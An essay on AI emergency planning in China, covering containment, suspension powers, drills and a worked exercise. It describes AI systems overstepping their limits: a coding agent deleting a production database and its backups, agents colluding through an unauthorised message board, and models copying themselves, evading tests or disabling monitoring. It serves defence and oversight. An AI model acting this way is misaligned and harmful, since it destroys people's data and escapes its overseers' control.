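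The reassuring results of 2025 are now a poor guide. In August 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced that the risk indices on its separate Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. In May, the newsletter had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. A developer that planned only for malicious users would leave out loss of control, where there has been less progress.

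### What Chinese developers have promised and done

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, endorsed AI Safety Commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body close to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). According to *AI Safety in China* (2025), the companies promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models rigorously and allow more outside oversight. The commitments have no binding enforcement, but CAICT asked the companies to describe their teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their methods, and pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies.

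An updated version in July 2025 added sections on international cooperation and on preventing frontier AI risks, and CAICT planned to promote it through disclosure and testing, as IT之家 (2025) reported. Its signatories included five companies that had not signed the first version.

Chinese developers have published much less about safety than they have promised. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but did not release the findings. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, the Chinese companies MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI signed international commitments that included publishing a safety framework, but none of them had done so by December 2025. Some companies elsewhere also broke this promise, as eight of the 20 signatories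 had published no framework.

Z.AI did more when it released GLM-5.3 in 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), the model was close to the best American models at hacking and had found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and other widely used software. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also attributes the delay in publishing the weights to cybersecurity risk.

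Staging the release gave defenders time to prepare and gave Z.AI the option of stopping. Both advantages largely ended when Z.AI published the weights. Its later framework with Concordia AI recommends practices for developers in general but does not commit Z.AI to its own thresholds.

In October 2026, the newsletter's headlines mentioned a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on cyberattacks by Kimi, another Chinese model. These suggest that companies are taking the subject more seriously, but none of them is known to have published an emergency plan for a catastrophic failure.

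### Detecting and containing a loss of control

Ordinary security plans are less suited to loss of control than to any other possible catastrophe. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as the failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Its advice is mainly for governments and developers outside China, but the technical problems are the same in China.

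**Detection** is difficult because experts don't agree on which warning signs matter most. Researchers have seen models deceive people, try to preserve themselves and replicate, but there is no common standard for when such behaviour should trigger an alarm. Developers do most of the testing themselves, and a model may behave differently in a test than in real use. Somani and colleagues want shared criteria, better benchmarks and more tracking of computing resources.

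**Escalation** has a similar gap. Industry safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when a loss of control should start an emergency response. A developer's plan would therefore need its own rule about who must be told and how quickly, and staff would have to practise it. The RAND report also recommends protected channels for employees to warn the government, which would help if managers ignored an alarm. *AI Safety in China* #20 reports that an updated expert draft of a Chinese AI law added whistleblower protection in 2025, but the draft isn't law.

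**Containment** depends on speed, because it may fail if a model gains significant resources before anyone notices. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough. A developer should therefore disconnect a suspected runaway model first and investigate afterwards, even though some disconnections will turn out to be unnecessary.

Chinese developers have had little official pressure to prepare for a catastrophic failure. *AI Safety in China* #24 reports that in November 2025 CAICT gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. CAICT still called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Political attention has grown since then. DigiChina's *Forum* identifies Xi's July 2026 speech as his first known mention of AI loss of control, but cautions that he may have meant something different by the term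 than AI safety researchers do.

### Orders to stop an experiment or a model

A developer should also plan for someone else deciding to stop its work. In 2025, the World Internet Conference, which CAC organises, published an expert report titled *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. The report proposed international emergency protocols for catastrophic risks, which would let countries suspend risky experiments and halt the deployment of models.

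The following year's report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), is more practical. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting thresholds in advance. It also recommends that people keep the ability to take over from a system, reduce its functions, return it to an earlier version or shut it down. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent contributed, though the report doesn't represent their companies' positions. The report found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

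Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. The Emergency Response Law probably lets the authorities suspend an AI service during an emergency, but the power Zhou proposes could be used on a model in development before an emergency began.

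The academy's model AI law, an earlier scholars' draft, would require providers to assess risks before and during deployment and to have risk management systems ready. Scholars produced more draft AI laws in 2026. Any emergency provisions in them have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them, and Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether a comprehensive law is needed. In essays summarised in *AI Safety in China* #21, Zhang Linghan, lead author of another expert draft, argues that AI calls for changes across many laws, not just one new one.

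Even before this debate ends, a company can decide who would receive a suspension order, how that person would confirm that it was genuine, and how engineers would stop a training run without destroying evidence. Without confirmation, someone could easily attack a competitor or shut down a service by forging an order.

### An outline of the plan

The table combines these proposals with the duties developers already have. "Required now" means a binding text imposes the duty. "Recommended" means the TC260 Guide or GB/T 45654-2025 advises the measure. "Proposed" covers researchers' suggestions and inferences from them.

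| Part of the plan | What it would contain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers: harm | Intrusions, data leaks and unlawful output | Required now |
| Triggers: abnormal signs | Unexpected changes to the weights, unusual inputs or outputs | Recommended |
| Triggers: dangerous capabilities | A test result past a yellow or red line, or one that leaves serious doubt | Proposed |
| Triggers: loss of control | A model that copies itself, disables monitoring or gains access nobody gave it | Proposed |
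| People in charge | Names and duties, in a plan signed by the head of the company | Required now |
| Power to suspend | A duty officer who can stop a model, test or training run without asking first | Proposed |
| Power to restart | A decision by someone outside the product team, after new tests | Proposed |
| Regulators and police | Contacts and deadlines for reporting incidents | Required now |
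| Early warning to regulators | A report on a dangerous test result before any incident | Proposed |
| Outside specialists | Agreements with security companies and other experts | Recommended |
| Computing providers | Contacts at any hour and an agreed way to freeze servers | Proposed |
| Hosted models: basic measures | Stop unlawful output and correct the model | Required now |
| Hosted models: recovery | Clean backups, and tests before the service returns | Recommended |
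| Hosted models: containment | Cancel access keys, disconnect tools and find every copy | Proposed |
| Public weights: product flaws | Act on a flaw, and report within 24 hours if it endangers national security or the public interest | Required now, though it is uncertain how far this covers weights |
| Public weights: wider response | Ask hosting sites to remove copies, warn users and help likely victims | Proposed |
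| Review | Audit the response and update the plan | Recommended |
| Blameless inquiry | Find the causes without punishing staff who report honestly | Proposed |

The **triggers** should be as specific as possible. A measurable trigger could be based on tests like CAICT's of 15 open-source coding models, in which people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. A developer could run the same kind of test and start its plan if the result exceeded a chosen percentage. Choosing that percentage would be a matter of judgement, because 10% could be tolerable for simple attacks but far too high for attacks on a power grid.

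The **power to suspend** a model is probably the most important item. If a duty officer needs approval from three executives first, a fast-moving model may already be on other servers by the time they agree. The officer must also be confident that a reasonable false alarm won't end their career. Restarting can be slower and should require more people, because commercial pressure will all favour switching the model back on.

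The best first step for a **hosted model**, one that runs on servers the developer controls, depends on the emergency and may be less drastic than a full shutdown. If a user is getting help with a pathogen, the developer can block the account, preserve the conversation and call the police while the service continues for everyone else. If an agent is making harmful mistakes, the developer can cut off its access to outside tools but still let it answer questions. If a model is trying to copy itself, the developer should disconnect it immediately.

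Many developers rent their servers, so the contract with the computing provider should specify who can ask the provider to freeze an account and how it checks that the request is real. The provider should keep a copy of the affected machines for investigators. Contracts won't help if the model has moved to the servers of a company the developer has no relationship with. CAC, MIIT or the police would then have to contact that company, and a government AI plan could make this much faster.

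### After the weights are public

Most of these measures fail once anyone can download the model. The developer can't see who is using it, block them or make them install an update. Tse and colleagues point out that version 2.0's safeguards for the yellow zone rely on identity checks, content filters and oversight of where a model runs, all of which the developer loses when it publishes the weights.

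Safety training remains in the model, but people can remove it. Methods that try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge are also fragile. In research that Tse and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data lasts longer, since users can't reactivate what the model never learned. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt.

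Developers therefore have to do most of the emergency work before release. They can modify the model as an attacker would, measure how dangerous it becomes, and release it in stages. After release, a few measures are left:

- Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and ModelScope can remove copies or check who downloads them, although altered versions may reappear under other names.
- Watermarks or "fingerprints" in the weights can help investigators trace a modified version to its source, unless someone removes them.
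- Developers can share warnings with each other and watch for similar abuse on services they still control.
- Potential victims can strengthen their defences.

The last of these may do the most good. When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, it also offered maintainers of open-source software the use of a GLM model to scan their code for bugs. Axios adds that Hugging Face had used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models, after safeguards stopped American models from helping. An emergency plan for a dangerous hacking model could include a list of software projects to contact and engineers to help them. There is no equally quick defence against a model that helps with biological weapons, which is a good reason to be more cautious about publishing one.

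Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their open-weight framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The RAND report expresses more concern, because people can run and modify open models without much oversight, which makes warning signs harder to detect. Whichever view is right, a developer of open models should keep loss of control in its emergency plan, because the model could escape from the developer's own servers before release.

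### Can companies set their own thresholds?

A company that chooses its own thresholds can set them so high that no model crosses them, or move them later. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems, which arise when one company bears the burden of restraint while its rivals carry on. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to put such policies into binding rules. They admit that government rules can be rigid and that companies left to regulate themselves may hide or underreport problems.

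Common minimum thresholds would be a reasonable compromise. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that leading companies' thresholds differ substantially in scope, detail and the types of risk they cover. It proposes a way to turn them into numerical minimums that outsiders can audit. Chinese regulators could set such minimums for the worst risks and let developers add stricter ones. The regulators are used to numerical tests, since GB/T 45654-2025 already has pass marks for a chatbot's answers.

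Minimums would work only if someone other than the developer checked the results. Until China has enough independent evaluators to do this, regulators could at least require companies to submit their thresholds, test methods and results, so that a large change from one model to the next would be visible.

### What if the tests miss the danger?

Zhang and colleagues concede that safety policies work best for risks that people can anticipate and measure. Testing has also become harder, because frontier models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A developer could therefore follow its policy perfectly and still release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody looked for.

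More testing would reduce this risk. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the relevant tests after any important change to the model's training data, tools or method of release. They also want developers to look at trends across releases, since several small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

The plan also needs triggers that don't depend on predicting the cause. Computing jobs that nobody ordered, unexplained traffic to outside servers and a system that keeps running after a stop command are all good reasons to act. The duty officer can suspend a hosted model on that evidence alone and investigate the cause later. The developer can't suspend a model this way once its weights are public, so it should require stronger evidence of safety before publishing them.

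## How would an AI plan be exercised and revised?

Article 32 of the 2024 Measures would require officials to exercise a special or departmental plan for AI at least once every three years. They would also have to revise it promptly if the risks, the institutions in charge or the available resources changed greatly. These rules apply to all kinds of emergency, and AI can change a lot in three years. Officials who exercised an AI plan in early 2024 could have waited until early 2027 to exercise it again, even though developers began reporting in between that agents had broken into outside systems.

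### How often, and who must take part

Article 32 requires every organisation that writes an emergency plan, including companies, to set up a system of exercises for the people, equipment and facilities the plan covers. The requirement to hold an exercise at least once every three years applies only to special and departmental plans. An AI developer that writes a plan must therefore practise it in some form, but can decide how often unless another rule sets an interval.

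The article also lists organisations that must hold "targeted" exercises. They include governments in areas prone to natural disasters, operators of important infrastructure and of water, power and gas supplies, mines, chemical businesses, public transport, hospitals and schools. AI developers aren't on the list. A large data centre might count as important infrastructure, though the Measures don't define the term. Hospitals must already hold exercises, so one that relies on an AI model could easily practise working without it.

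The 2025 National Plan also requires the lead department or national command body to draw up an exercise schedule and keep to it, but sets no interval between exercises.

The national cybersecurity plan and MIIT's plan for the public internet are stricter, requiring exercises every year. The TC260 Guide recommends drills but apparently doesn't specify how often. An AI annex to the cybersecurity plan would therefore have to be exercised yearly from the start, while a new special plan would need an exercise only once every three years unless its drafters set a shorter interval.

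### What an assessment has to cover

Article 33 requires the organisers of an exercise to assess how it went, whether the plan was practical, how well command and cooperation between organisations worked, how the responders performed and whether the equipment suited the task. They also collect suggestions for improving the plan and the preparations behind it. Emergency management departments can assess the exercises of lower levels of government, and the Measures encourage organisers to bring in outside professionals.

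Outside assessors would be especially useful in AI exercises. A ministry that wrote the plan, ran the exercise and assessed the results would have little reason to report that its own shutdown procedure had failed.

GB/T 46791-2025, the recommended standard on building scenarios, has a more precise set of questions about how plans fit together. Assessors compare what different plans prescribe on four points:

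- who carries out each task, and in what order
- where reports go, by what deadline and in what form
- how responders obtain the same equipment or teams
- how command changes hands when the response level rises.

The last point is the most likely to cause trouble in an AI emergency. In one night, a developer might follow its own plan, then MIIT's, and then take direction from a national headquarters. If one plan requires the developer to keep reporting to MIIT and another requires it to switch to CAC, an exercise should expose the conflict.

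### Discussion exercises and live exercises

In a discussion exercise, often called a tabletop exercise, participants hear about an unfolding emergency and explain what they would do. It's cheap, doesn't interrupt anyone's work and suits questions of authority, such as who can order a cloud company to freeze a customer's machines. The Measures let organisers choose the form of an exercise.

Participants in a live exercise carry out the response themselves. For example, engineers cancel real passwords on a test system, duty officers answer the telephone at night, and a hospital ward runs on paper for an hour. The exercise can reveal that a backup doesn't open or that a contact has left the company. In a discussion exercise, a participant can say that the engineers have restored the backup, and nobody in the room can disprove it.

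An AI plan needs both, preferably with the discussion first, because timing a shutdown is of little use until the participants have agreed on who can order it.

### Do Chinese plans and drills work?

In its interview about the 2024 Measures, MEM acknowledged that drills were not realistic enough and achieved too little. GB/T 46791-2025 and MEM's note on the draft Measures also criticize weak links and poor quality.

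This criticism is credible because the ministry responsible for guiding the system had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults. But it is also vague, because neither the interview nor the standard gives the share of plans that failed, the number of drills that followed a script or the method behind the judgement. We therefore can't tell whether the problem affects most plans or a conspicuous minority.

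Academic work offers more explanation but little more measurement. In *突发事件应急预案的若干理论与实践问题思辨*, Jiang Chuansheng, Zhang Jian and Hu Cheng (姜传胜、张戬、胡成, 2024) start with visible problems in emergency plans, then examine their causes and propose remedies. Their institutions include a national research academy for workplace safety and Beijing's emergency management bureau. They discuss how real drafting groups differ from the ideal, how risk assessment feeds into a plan, confusion between responding to a warning and responding to an emergency, and how to judge whether a plan is effective. The study is conceptual and doesn't draw on a survey or a count of plans.

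Jiang and colleagues recommend examining every stage of a plan, from drafting to revision, and focusing more on the process than the outcome. This approach has some appeal for AI, because a country with few AI emergencies has few outcomes to study. But a department can complete every step of a process and still be unable to stop a faulty agent. Exercises with measurable results would partly make up for the lack of real emergencies.

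Copied text is easy to find in emergency plans. Shared definitions, like the one in Chongqing's overall plan, are harmless and help officials understand each other. Copying causes problems when a city copies command arrangements or a company copies a shutdown procedure that its own engineers can't carry out. There are no reliable public figures on how often that happens.

The 2024 Measures address several of these complaints. MEM expects the detailed rules on assessing exercises to make drills more realistic and productive. The ministry also encourages drafters to base plans on scenarios, adds a check on how plans link to one another before approval, and brings working handbooks into the plan system. Article 29 requires drafters to track how their plan is carried out and to find out what the public and the organisations involved think of it.

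Officials still have only weak incentives to hold difficult exercises. The Measures don't require unannounced exercises or the publication of results, and outside assessment is optional. Under the 2025 National Plan, officials can face consequences for failing to hold regular exercises, but an easy exercise with an outcome known in advance satisfies that rule. An AI plan could address this by requiring at least one unannounced element and a short public account of what went wrong.

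### Exercises that have already taken place

China has long experience with live cybersecurity drills. In the Ministry of Public Security's "network protection" (护网) exercises, professional teams try to break into real government and company systems while the owners defend them. Such a drill would be good practice for defending against an attack by an AI agent, but it would do little to prepare a developer to stop its own product on other people's machines.

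No exercise of an AI incident in China is publicly known as of early December 2026. The closest event is a testing initiative that CNCERT, the national network emergency centre, announced on 18 May 2026 under the guidance of CAC and other agencies. Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026) classes it under design and testing standards. Such tests can find weaknesses in a system, but they don't show whether CAC, MIIT and a developer can work together in an emergency. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan joined foreign experts in September 2024 in urging governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness".

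Foreign governments and researchers have run several discussion exercises. The American cybersecurity agency CISA held an early one with officials and companies in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. CISA kept the scenario secret, as is usual, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

The most relevant exercises for a Chinese plan are four that RAND ran in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, participants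 learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread through systems around the world.

Participants' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to deter it from acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue agent had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. Since they could hardly do both, they looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

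The participants also didn't know which systems they could shut down individually, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They noted that the government would depend on network owners to learn what the agents were doing. Many wanted a plan for finding compromised systems, tracking them and switching them off, and said the United States had not done the work to write one.

Chinese officials would probably face the same uncertainty. If an attack seemed to come from the United States, the security ministries and the armed forces would have a strong claim to lead. If the cause turned out to be a runaway agent, CAC would need American help. An AI plan could list in advance the steps responders should take before anyone knows the cause.

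*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France that found a different weakness. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. The second turn added a competing model with the same abilities, few safeguards and weights that anyone could download, so the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

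Without agreed thresholds, participants spent time debating whether they had a national crisis instead of responding to it. They had no independent way to judge the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to share. The state had funded the developer, so acting against it would also have meant admitting a failure. A Chinese ministry or city that has invested in a local AI company could face the same problem. On public communication, Shamir and colleagues found that participants preferred specific advice for the most exposed organisations to broad warnings or silence.

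RAND has also tested a biological scenario, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus caused a pandemic. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a companion report with the same main title, covers ten exercises with 119 participants on this scenario.

AI companies hold their own exercises but reveal little about them. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have been working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold preparedness exercises, while Anthropic declined to comment. Much of the planning it describes concerns politics, especially how to educate members of Congress, so it provides little evidence about whether the companies could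 contain a model.

This evidence has limits. Participants in a two-hour discussion can identify information they lack, but the exercise can't show that having it would have led to a better decision. The designers' choice of scenarios also influences the findings, since a group that hears about rogue agents will naturally ask for a plan to deal with them. The gaps participants found are still worth knowing about, because a Chinese exercise could check for each of them.

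### A worked exercise: the agent that deletes files

The illustrative exercise below uses invented figures but is based on a real incident. In April 2026, a coding agent in the Cursor programming tool, running on Anthropic's Claude, deleted the production database and related backups of a software company called PocketOS. Hu Hanyan and Qin Sheng (胡含嫣、秦盛, 2026), in *智能体“越狱”，风险如何防范？*, add that the deletion disrupted the business of PocketOS's customers before the company recovered the data.

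In the exercise, a company in Shenzhen makes an office agent that files documents and removes duplicates. The company runs the agent on its own servers for 3 million users. Another 6,000 organisations run their own copies on machines they rent from a dozen cloud companies, some of them abroad, and these copies install updates automatically. One night, a faulty update makes the agent treat old files as duplicates. The agent deletes them, then deletes the backups to free up space. A separate feature that the company added for reliability restarts the agent whenever it stops.

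The participants are the developer, CAC, MIIT, the police, the Foreign Ministry, a health commission, a hospital and two cloud companies. MEM observes how the plans fit together, and independent assessors record the results. The organisers compress eight hours into a morning's discussion and don't tell participants at the start that the cause is a faulty update.

| Time | What participants learn | Who must decide | The decision |
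|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Deletions have risen to 20 times the normal rate, but no user has complained | The developer's duty officer | Take away the agent's ability to delete files, or wait for proof |
| 02:40 | The hospital is missing files, and the logs show valid passwords, as they would after a theft | The developer and the police | Report an attack, a fault or an unknown cause |
| 03:10 | The developer has stopped its own service, but the 6,000 outside copies are still deleting files | The developer and the first cloud company | Whether the cloud company may freeze machines that its customers rent |
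| 03:50 | The second cloud company has no contract with the developer and won't act without an official order | CAC and MIIT | Who gives the order, and under which law |
| 04:30 | A frozen machine also ran the hospital's appointment system | The health commission and the first cloud company | Release the machine, or keep it frozen and use paper |
| 05:30 | Some machines have come back on, and the agent has restarted with them | The developer and both cloud companies | How to remove the faulty version before any machine restarts |
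| 07:00 | 150 copies are still running abroad, and people online blame a foreign attack | CAC and the Foreign Ministry | Whom to contact abroad, and what to tell the public |
| 10:00 | The developer has a repaired version and wants to restart by noon | CAC and independent testers | Who tests the repair, and who approves the restart |

The event at 02:40 tests the main problem from the American exercises. If the duty officer waits to learn whether the cause is a thief or a bug, the company will lose more files. Reporting the cause as unknown is better, since cutting off the agent's access helps in either case.

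At 05:30, participants learn that stopping a system and removing the threat are separate tasks. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides a response into containment, which halts the incident, and neutralisation, which removes its cause. If responders lift containment before neutralising the threat, they return to the situation they started with. The framework is meant for catastrophes far worse than the incident in this exercise, and its hardest cases involve an AI system that deliberately leaves dormant copies on other devices. Here, an ordinary restart feature produces the same result by accident. Even one surviving copy matters if it can still reach a customer's files.

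For accidental failures, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers. A breaker could suspend the agent's access to files once deletions passed a set limit. That could end most of the emergency at 02:10 if the limit also applied to the outside copies. The organisers should test whether the developer has such a limit and whether it works, then tell everyone to assume that it failed.

A live exercise would follow in the afternoon. The organisers would place 200 harmless test copies on servers at several cloud companies. These copies would rename dummy files and couldn't touch anything else. The developer and the cloud companies would have to find them, cancel their access keys and stop them from restarting. Only the assessors would know where all 200 were, so they could count how many were still missing, which nobody could do in a real incident.

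| Measure | Suggested target | How assessors check it |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the first alert to the end of deletions on the developer's own service | 10 minutes | Compare the alert with the system's records |
| First report to the authorities | Within one hour, marked "cause unknown" if necessary | Check when it arrived and whether the right body received it |
| Outside copies found and stopped | 95% in four hours, all within a day | Compare with the 200 test copies |
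| Agreement on who is in command | Everyone names the same body at 04:00 | Ask each participant separately |
| Conflicting orders to companies | None | Review the messages sent |
| Copies that restart after removal | None | Switch the servers off and on again |
| Recovery of lost data | A sample department has its files back within a day | Restore them from a backup that the agent couldn't reach |
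| Approval of the repaired version | Testers outside the developer have approved it | Check their results against the original fault |

The one-hour target is stricter than the four hours normally allowed for a serious cybersecurity incident. The other figures are starting points, and organisers should adjust them after the first exercise. If every participant meets every target, the scenario was probably too easy.

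Hu Naying (呼娜英, 2026), who works on AI security governance at CAICT, called for much the same measures on stopping, access and records in *AI越界警示*, an article for Xinhua. Hu argued that where an agent can touch money, important data or production equipment, people must be able to halt its task, withdraw its permissions and trace who was responsible. Hu also warned that abnormal behaviour can be hidden among many normal operations, so checking only an agent's final answer may not reveal it. The assessors should therefore mix the deletions with ordinary filing work to make the first alert harder to notice.

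A second exercise could let the faulty agents pass instructions to each other in shared files, so that cleaning one machine at a time would no longer work. An independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which Hu and Qin summarise, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

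### When officials would have to revise the plan

Article 34 requires every organisation with a plan to assess it regularly. Local governments and their departments should in principle do so every three years, though Shanghai has shortened this to two years for its special plans. The Measures set no interval for national plans. The yearly review in the existing cybersecurity and data plans would be a sensible model for an AI plan.

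Article 35 lists six situations in which an organisation must revise a plan promptly rather than wait for the next assessment. The AI examples in the table are inferences.

| Trigger in Article 35 | Example for an AI plan |
|---|---|
| A major change in relevant laws, rules, standards or higher-level plans | The mandatory standard on AI agents takes effect |
| A major change in the command body or its duties | The State Council moves AI incidents from CAC to a new agency |
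| A major change in the risks | Tests show that models can copy themselves much faster than the plan assumes |
| A major change in important emergency resources | The main independent testing laboratory closes |
| A real response or an exercise reveals a problem that needs a major change | Two ministries give a cloud company opposite orders |
| Any other situation in which the organisation thinks revision is necessary | A foreign incident exposes a weakness that Chinese systems share |

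The clearest case would be a reorganisation that gave CAC's role in AI emergencies to another body. The plan would then name the wrong commander, and the second trigger would apply immediately.

It is harder to say whether the release of a more capable model should trigger a revision, because most releases don't change what responders have to do. The third trigger requires a "major" change in risk, but the Measures don't define "major". It would help if the plan listed its assumptions, for example that responders have two hours before an escaped model spreads widely, or that a developer can recognise its own model on another company's servers. A test or incident that disproved an assumption would then count as a major change.

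Developers would have to supply much of this information. Hu points out that one round of testing can't cover later updates, new tools and wider permissions, and recommends a new assessment after each significant change. These assessments should be far more frequent than revisions of the plan. For example, giving an agent access to a bank's payment system might require new tests the same day, but the national plan would change only if the results showed that the plan's procedures no longer worked.

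Article 35 requires "timely" (及时) revision but sets no deadline, and it largely leaves the decision to the organisation that wrote the plan. A ministry that was busy, or reluctant to reopen an argument about who leads, could avoid revising its plan by deciding that a change was not major. Article 37 allows companies, social organisations and citizens to propose revisions, so a researcher who found a flaw could write to the drafting department, though the article doesn't require the department to reply.

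Real emergencies would create more pressure to revise the AI plan. After a particularly major one, the 2025 National Plan requires an investigation team to find the cause, review the response and submit proposed improvements to the Party leadership and the State Council. The National Plan also requires local governments to review the previous year's emergencies, which could bring smaller AI incidents to the attention of officials who hadn't handled them.

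### A stable plan with handbooks that change

Revision can take a long time because Article 36 requires any change to command, procedures, main measures or severity grades to go through the full process again, including filing and publication. For a national special plan, the process also includes MEM's coordination check and another decision by the State Council.

Drafters can reduce the need for full reapproval by putting fast-changing details in working handbooks. Article 17 also directs rescue and support teams to write action plans for their tasks. The Measures set out no approval procedure for either kind of document, so a department could presumably update them itself.

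| Subject | Main plan | Handbook or action plan |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Which body leads, and when the lead passes to another | Names, night telephone numbers and deputies |
| Severity | Grades based on harm, the sectors affected and whether anyone can stop the system | Tests and warning signs that help staff estimate the grade |
| Containment | The duty to isolate a dangerous system, and who can order it | Steps for each type of model, agent and cloud service |
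| Reporting | Deadlines and the bodies that receive reports | Forms that ask for the model's version, tools and known copies |
| Restart | Independent testing before a service returns | The current tests and the laboratories that can run them |

Suppose a new AI agent can move between cloud companies by renting servers itself. The handbook could be updated quickly with instructions for tracing its payments and closing its rental accounts, because the plan would already include the duty to isolate a dangerous system. But if tracing those payments required the central bank to join the command body, the plan's command structure and duties would change, and the full revision process would apply.

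Departments might be tempted to put too much in handbooks to avoid reapproval. A ministry could call a severity threshold a "technical indicator", for example, even though officials would still use it to decide how serious an event was. Only the State Council or a department it chooses can set the grades, so a handbook can help staff apply a grade but shouldn't change one. A grade in the main plan based on "a system that its developer cannot stop" will still make sense after several generations of models, while one based on a score in a 2026 test may not.

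A handbook also has to reach the people who use it. The Measures don't require anyone to publish or file one, so a cloud company could be working from instructions that CAC replaced months earlier. CAC could date each version, send changes to every company with a task under the plan, and ask each one to confirm that its duty staff have received them. Handbooks would need testing more often than the plan. Calling a few of the listed numbers each month, at night and without warning, would take minutes and catch the most common fault, which is a number that no longer reaches the right person.
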